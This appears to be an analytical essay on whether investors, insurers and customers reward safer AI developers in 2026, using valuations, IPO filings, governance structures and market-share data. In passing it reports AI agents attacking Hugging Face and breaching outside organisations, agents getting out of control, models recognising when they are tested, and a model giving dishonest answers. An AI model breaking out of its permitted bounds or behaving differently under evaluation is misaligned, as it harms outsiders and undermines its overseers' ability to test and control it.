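Investors have reason to dislike a careless developer. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was how misbehaving models would affect the company's ability to grow. Lawsuits can also be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

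Investors would also worry about losing a licence or a government contract, but that worry doesn't always lead them to favour safety. The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model, so an investor who cared only about government sales might have wanted fewer restrictions.

Shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose that rushing a model adds $20 billion to the value of a $1 trillion developer but brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster that bankrupts it. Its shareholders gain $20 billion against an expected loss of $10 billion, so they favour rushing. If the disaster would also cost everyone else $5 trillion, the expected loss to outsiders is $50 billion.

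Investors who own shares in many companies may see this differently. If $2 trillion of the damage fell on other listed companies, someone who owned 1 percent of every listed company would expect to lose more from the rush than they gained. Such investors also have less reason to want developers to race. In Choi and colleagues' main example, the two firms earned more if both waited than if both rushed, so an investor with equal stakes in both would prefer them to wait. But this investor would still tolerate harm to people rather than companies, such as fraud against pensioners.

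Some investors with stakes in more than one AI developer also profit from the race to build AI. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its IPO. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of the shares, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, and offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment. Broadcom could therefore lose sales from a delay that reduced the risk of disaster.

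The risk of the worst disasters may not affect prices, because an investor who thinks extinction is likely can't profit from being right. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi observed that the two perform identically if AI kills everyone.

### Valuations before and after the incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models at the end of that month. Neither company was publicly traded, so the best available evidence of how investors reacted is what they offered before and after these events.

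| Date in 2026 | Developer | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | Completed round |
| Late May | Anthropic | $965 billion | Completed round |
| 29 September | OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | Target, from unnamed sources |
| Early October | Anthropic | $2 trillion | Under discussion |
| November | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Partly completed round, from unnamed sources |
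| 18 November | Anthropic | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with employees' options and restricted shares | IPO price |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gives the May figure. Torrence, Ludlow and Ghaffary reported OpenAI's September target, along with a plan to raise at least $30 billion, in *OpenAI eyes raising $30 billion in funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Reuters relayed their report the same day.

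Investors valued both companies more highly after the incidents than before. But both businesses were growing fast, so the higher valuations don't prove that investors ignored the incidents. OpenAI's valuation rose 47 percent between March and November, while its run rate reportedly rose more than 70 percent in the third quarter alone. Without the incidents, its valuation might have risen further.

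By November OpenAI had scaled back its planned funding round from $30 billion to as much as $20 billion, but the reported reasons had little to do with Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change in mood to worries about infrastructure spending and possible obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections.

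The lower price also took little extra control from OpenAI's existing owners. Selling $15 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion gives new investors about 1.2 percent of the company, compared with 1.1 percent at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI would be hurt much more if investors refused to put in any money, or if it had to raise hundreds of billions of dollars at the lower valuation.

Investors also did not clearly punish OpenAI for delaying a release. OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards. That same week, a source told Torrence and colleagues that investors were driving the demand for the new funding round. Investors may have expected a short delay, or thought that releasing the model would cause an expensive scandal.

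Sam Altman seems to expect stock-market investors to be less patient. He said that OpenAI wanted to make some of its decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company" and would not list in 2026. AI shares later fell, which gave OpenAI another reason to wait, but he had already ruled out a 2026 listing.

### The day the slowdown reached the stock market

Dario Amodei published his call to slow frontier development on Saturday 12 September, and markets had their first chance to react on Monday. By late that morning, Nvidia had fallen more than 3 percent and an index of semiconductor companies almost 6 percent, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). But Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent.

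Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would let the big technology companies stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. Chipmakers would lose sales. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that Meta and other developers could catch up if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down. On either explanation, investors were judging who would profit from a slowdown, and some developers seemed likely to benefit.

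SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 11 percent that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Investors may have been punishing the slowdown, but Altman had also just said it was an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its stake on the open market.

A proper event study would estimate how much each share normally moves with the market and count only the movement beyond that. The Nasdaq fell about 1 percent in early trading, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. If Nvidia usually moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, the market's decline would explain about half of its fall. Oil prices and bond yields also rose that day, which could have hurt technology shares. Some chipmakers recovered before the close, according to International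 Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

In an older case, investors punished an embarrassing mistake. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. The error hurt nobody, but it suggested that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI.

These cases suggest that investors react to bad publicity when it casts doubt on a company's ability to compete, and to delays when they threaten the company's sales. There is little sign that investors punish a company simply for harming outsiders. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Anthropic went public while facing a lawsuit from advocacy groups, which alleged that it and other developers had knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic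 still sold its shares above its planned range of $70 to $78.

### Safety as a risk and as a cost

Anthropic is unusually frank about danger in its offering documents. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, risk factors filled about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of a draft that Reuters saw in September, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic also admitted that its models may recognise when they are being tested.

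The length of the list is weaker evidence of Anthropic's caution than it seems. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Disclosure also protects a company if shareholders later claim that it misled them.

Anthropic told investors less about what safety costs. It called the work "resource-intensive", said that the returns were unclear, and gave no spending figure. It had separately said that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. Investors can't tell from this whether Anthropic spends more on safety than its rivals, so they would find it hard to reward the company for doing so.

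In the documents, Anthropic also presented safety as a selling point, saying that it reinforces its models' capabilities. But thezvi reads the public version as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that using AI this way could produce new models too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, so it was asking investors to fund an acceleration that it also described as a danger.

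Anthropic's spending commitments make a delay more expensive. It had $69.8 billion due within 12 months, and much of its infrastructure costs the same however much customers use its models. If it held back a new model for three months, it would still owe about $17 billion over that period. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its IPO after fees, on top of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September. Together, these would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate, though its total commitments are far larger.

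On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently didn't mind the promise, but it had not yet cost them any money.

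### Who can overrule the shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI have legal structures meant to keep investors from forcing them to put profit first. Both run their businesses as *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and so can give up some profit for safety. But this gives little power to the people the purpose is meant to protect, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance.

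Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can also remove them but can't fire the chief executive directly.

By October 2026, the Trust had filled three of the four board seats it controls and left the fourth empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). There were also three other directors, and Amodei could break a tie, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or of its directors stopping a release.

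Critics have doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist stockholders. The Trust's designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders would check the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replied that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The agreement governing the Trust is still not public.

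The IPO gave the founders more power. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, though not on the Trust's directors. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This arrangement prevents outside investors from taking over the company, but it also makes the company's safety depend heavily on seven people who own a lot of its stock. They have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, so they personally gain less from a high share price.

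This arrangement also blocks shareholders who want more safety. Activist shareholders at Meta spent years trying to raise child safety concerns at annual meetings, and the company resisted them until it faced the settlement. At Anthropic, any similar proposal would fail if the founders opposed it. Unhappy shareholders could still sell, but the company already has the money from its offering, and the fall in its shares from $111.50 at the first trade to $88.91 at the next day's close did not reduce that amount. A lasting fall would matter more, because it would make employees' shares less valuable and future fundraising more expensive.

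At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can replace the directors of the public benefit corporation. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee can halt a release. On paper, this gives the foundation firmer control than Anthropic's Trust has. But one observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement because its structure made it hard to get a good IPO valuation.

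In November 2023, under an earlier structure, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors pushed for his return. The board could not compel employees to stay or investors to keep funding the company. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

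### Insurers

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm to outsiders than shareholders do, because liability insurance pays the people a company has injured. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million claim from 4 percent to 1 percent. The insurer expects to save $3 million, so it can offer a premium discount of more than $2 million and still save money, which gives the developer a reason to run the test even if customers never hear of it.

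This works only if insurers will cover the risk. In late 2025, WR Berkley and other large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An exclusion leaves a company to pay for the harm itself, which may make it more careful, but insurers then have no reason to inspect its work.

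The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, offers insurance for AI agents and ties it to audits against the company's own safety standard. A buyer of such an agent would learn something about it that ordinary use doesn't reveal, and would learn it from a firm that loses money if the audit is too lenient.

Policies have limits, though, and an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above them. Suppose a developer has $500 million of cover and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for a $1 million test that removed the danger.

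## Whether safer developers have gained ground

Selection can work even if no customer, official or investor cares about safety, as long as careful developers end up with more of the market than careless ones.

At first sight, safer developers have gained ground. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got the highest grade of nine companies and OpenAI the second highest. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among the businesses whose spending Ramp tracks.

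| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index grade, 2026 | C+ | C |
| Share of Ramp's businesses paying, October 2025 | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| Share of Ramp's businesses paying, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Nearly three times Anthropic's |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion at 31 October (company filing) | About $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |

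Freedom Bunker gives the business shares for both years. The 2025 revenue comparison and Anthropic's third-quarter figure come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic's run rate comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

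OpenAI remains far ahead with consumers, and says it has 1.2 billion weekly users.

The gap in run rates may also be smaller than it looks. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said the higher figure, which one report gave as $68 billion, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. If so, the two companies were close on a comparable basis at the end of September, when Anthropic's run rate was probably between the $65 billion it reported for July and the $81 billion it reported for October.

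Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which investors took an August estimate of $40 billion and added the 70 percent growth OpenAI had told them about, which also gives $68 billion. Both accounts could be true if the $40 billion already included partners' sales. The $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's reported revenue better. If the run rate grew 70 percent to $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $29 billion and averaged roughly $40 billion a year, which is about $10 billion in revenue for the quarter.

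### Three explanations for Anthropic's growth

Two companies are too few to show whether the market favors safer developers, since the safer one would come out ahead half the time even if safety had no effect on sales. Their safety grades are also disputed and not far apart. Anthropic already had its reputation for safety in 2025, when OpenAI was earning nearly three times as much. A reputation can take time to increase sales, but Anthropic's growth also coincided with its success in selling coding tools.

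At least three explanations fit the table, and they predict different things elsewhere:

- **Safety sells.** Customers should leave a developer after a serious incident or a broken promise, and pay more for a safer model even if it does their work no better.
- **Capability sells.** Customers should follow new models and lower prices, whatever the developer has done. A careless developer with a good model should gain.
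- **Both come from the same engineering skill.** A team that is good at testing and controlling its models should make them safer and more useful. Safer developers would then gain customers who never think about safety, but an incident that doesn't affect the product would cost them little.

If customers chose Claude because it writes good code, they may leave as soon as a careless rival's model writes better code. The market would then reward safety only as long as the safest developer also had the best product.

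Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter. New models may also be safer, but programmers can't judge that as easily as code quality, which they can test in an afternoon.

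Anthropic's growth may also be partly due to its choice of customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, which could have helped a careless developer just as much.

### Growth after the break-ins

In July 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during tests. If customers favour safer developers, both companies should have lost business, or at least grown more slowly than they otherwise would have.

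OpenAI said that its revenue run rate rose more than 70 percent in the third quarter and that the part from business customers doubled. Its share of Ramp's businesses was almost 40 percent in July, about 39.5 percent in August and 40.6 percent in September. Anthropic's share was almost 44 percent in July and about the same in September, then rose to 44.8 percent in October.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, but customers had reasons other than the breaches to hold back. In thezvi's view, people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, while OpenAI's were impressive. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, quotes Kharazian as saying in August that developers increasingly chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was held back by its price and its rules on storing customers'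 data. Concern about the breaches would not easily explain why OpenAI gained on Anthropic, since OpenAI's incident was at least as alarming.

OpenAI could have lost revenue because of the attack and still grown this fast. If it lost 5 percent, its run rate would have grown by 79 percent without the attack instead of 70, and nobody outside the company could tell the difference. OpenAI also made a fivefold price cut in July, which may have attracted customers who would otherwise have hesitated.

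Businesses' spending on AI slowed after July, but probably not because of worries about safety. In Ramp's data, their spending on tokens jumped 42 percent in July and then grew only 1.5 percent over August and September combined. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices. Customers who were worried about safety would more likely have used less AI, but the number of tokens businesses used kept rising. The share of businesses paying for any AI also grew a little faster each month, by 0.4 percentage points in August, about 0.6 in September and 1 in October.

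Customers who did object had few alternatives. The two leading developers had both breached outsiders, and Google had an incident that was not yet public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that an incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. If customers do blame the whole industry, a careful developer is harmed by its rivals' mistakes and benefits less from avoiding its own.

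### Grok

xAI, which Ramp now lists as SpaceXAI, is a harder test for the view that safety sells. It got an F in the AI Safety Index. Its chatbot Grok caused one scandal in July 2025 with antisemitic posts and another around the turn of the year with sexualised images of real people.

Developers kept buying from xAI anyway. The month after the first scandal, its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 quickly won a large share of the traffic on OpenRouter. xAI had released the model even though its rate of dishonest answers on a test exceeded the limit in xAI's own new rule. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay xAI rose from about 3.5 percent in August 2026 to 6.3 percent in October. Kharazian attributes the rise to strong coding tools and a popular agent, and says xAI is the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's dataset.

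A business that uses Grok to write code is not harmed when Grok generates an abusive image, and its customers may never know which model its programmers used. The victims were mostly outsiders, whom the discipline condition does not cover. These figures don't cover consumers, who were closer to the scandals and may have reacted differently.

The scandals may still have hurt xAI's business. Its share of Ramp's businesses is only about a seventh of Anthropic's, and a company that ruled Grok out from the start wouldn't be counted as a lost customer. But a low safety grade alone doesn't explain a small share. Mistral, which also got an F, had less than 1 percent of Ramp's businesses in September, according to Ramp, and wasn't catching up.

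xAI's progress also counts against the strongest version of the shared-skill explanation, in which careless companies can't build competitive products. A narrower version fits better. Programmers notice when an agent deletes their files, so a company selling to them has to prevent it, which may be why Grok 4.7 did well on Arena's Alignment Index. They won't notice if the company hasn't prepared for a catastrophe.

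### What holding back cost OpenAI

After its agents got out of control in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models in August and again in September. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its safety standards.

A pause in training should affect sales only when the delayed model would have gone on sale. In September, OpenAI had newly launched GPT-6, and Hindustan Times reports a surge in sales. But OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter.

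The unnamed sources blame this mostly on the weak debut of GPT-6.2. That can't explain everything that happened in October, because thezvi was still waiting for GPT-6.2 when Anthropic's share filing became public on the 26th. The absence of GPT-6.1 Astra might explain part of it.

The shortfall gives a rough idea of how much shelving the model could have cost. If $50 billion was 20 percent below the outlook, OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, a difference of about $1 billion a month. Shelving the model probably cost less than that, since GPT-6.2 also disappointed customers and the outlook may have included growth that OpenAI expected in December.

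OpenAI's rivals gained customers in October. Anthropic's share of Ramp's business customers rose 1.1 percentage points and xAI's rose 2.2, while OpenAI's didn't change. But businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and only 0.5 percent at Anthropic. Anthropic had also just released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered the best model available, so Anthropic might have gained as much even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on time.

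Whether such a delay does lasting damage depends on how long customers stay with the developer that got ahead. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. That makes one delay easier to survive, because a developer can win customers back with its next model. In the terms of Choi and colleagues' model, the early firm keeps a smaller share of the market, so firms have less reason to race. A developer that is late every time would suffer more, since so much revenue comes from recent models. Anthropic similarly warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them.

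### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place.

Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky's reason was the pressure the old pledge created, since finding dangerous capabilities in a model could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building.

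Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher thinks the pledge failed because it bound only Anthropic, and she expects other developers to follow its example and weaken their own rules.

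Kaplan and Gallagher largely agree about why the promise was hard to keep but disagree about what follows from that. Anthropic can argue that if it paused alone, less careful companies would release equally dangerous models. But the pledge was meant for exactly those times when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic removed it before customers or the public could see whether the company would keep it.

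The decision is also evidence about demand, since Anthropic knows its customers better than outsiders do. If it had expected enough of them to reward a pause, pausing would have been less of a commercial threat. Anthropic may also have worried about losing influence over the industry, but Karnofsky's account gives a lot of weight to financial concerns.

Customers didn't visibly punish the change. Anthropic's revenue grew 145 percent in the following quarter, and it overtook OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp that spring. But the new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use of Claude. Many people who heard about the company that week heard that it was standing up to the Pentagon, and probably few read its revised policy.

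The change shows a weakness in relying on customers to select safer developers. In Kartik and colleagues' model of elections, some politicians always work hard, so voters who find one can safely keep them. But a company can change its policy after customers have chosen it. A firm that picked Claude in 2025 because of the pledge was getting a different promise a year later, and would have to switch suppliers again to act on its original preference. By then, it might find that no rival offered the old promise either.

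### What buyers pay extra for

Some customers pay much more for Claude than they would for an alternative. Yeni Şafak reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic therefore handled less than half of the traffic, so the average price customers paid for a given amount of text from Claude was almost double that of the other models, or higher.

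Customers could be paying that premium for several things at once. Claude may write better code, make fewer things up or be harder to trick into revealing secrets. All of these benefit the customer directly, and businesses told Kahn that they valued them. The price doesn't show how much more, if anything, customers would pay to protect strangers.

The data retention rule for Fable 5 comes closer to separating these motives. Anthropic told customers it had to keep their data for 30 days, a requirement that Kharazian attributes to regulators. Stored conversations can help a developer detect misuse, such as someone planning a cyberattack over several days. That would mostly benefit people other than the customer, whose data could leak. Both Kharazian and thezvi list data retention among the reasons Fable 5 did less well than Anthropic hoped. If the rule was meant to detect misuse, some customers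 put their own data security ahead of other people's safety. But Fable 5 was also expensive, so it isn't clear how many customers avoided it because of the rule.

Anthropic also warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have to list such possibilities, so the warning isn't evidence that many customers did this. Still, some business customers could see a stand that protects people other than customers as a risk to their own supply, whatever they think of mass surveillance.

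A *choice experiment* could separate these motives better than sales figures can. Researchers would show buyers pairs of models that differ in price, error rate, data security and protection for outsiders, and ask which they would choose. Suppose two models differ only in that an outside auditor has checked whether one of them helps users make weapons, and 80 percent of buyers choose the audited model when the prices are equal. If the split falls to 50–50 when the audited model costs $3 a month more, the typical buyer values the audit at about $3 a month. Repeating this for error rate and data security would let researchers compare the value of all three in dollars.

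People may exaggerate in such an experiment, because they give up nothing by choosing the responsible option. A developer could get a more reliable answer by selling both versions and counting purchases.

Even then, buyers who would pay little for protection against catastrophe might still care about it. A subscriber might refuse to pay an extra $3 because one person's payment would barely change the risk, but still vote for a law that added $3 to everybody's bill.
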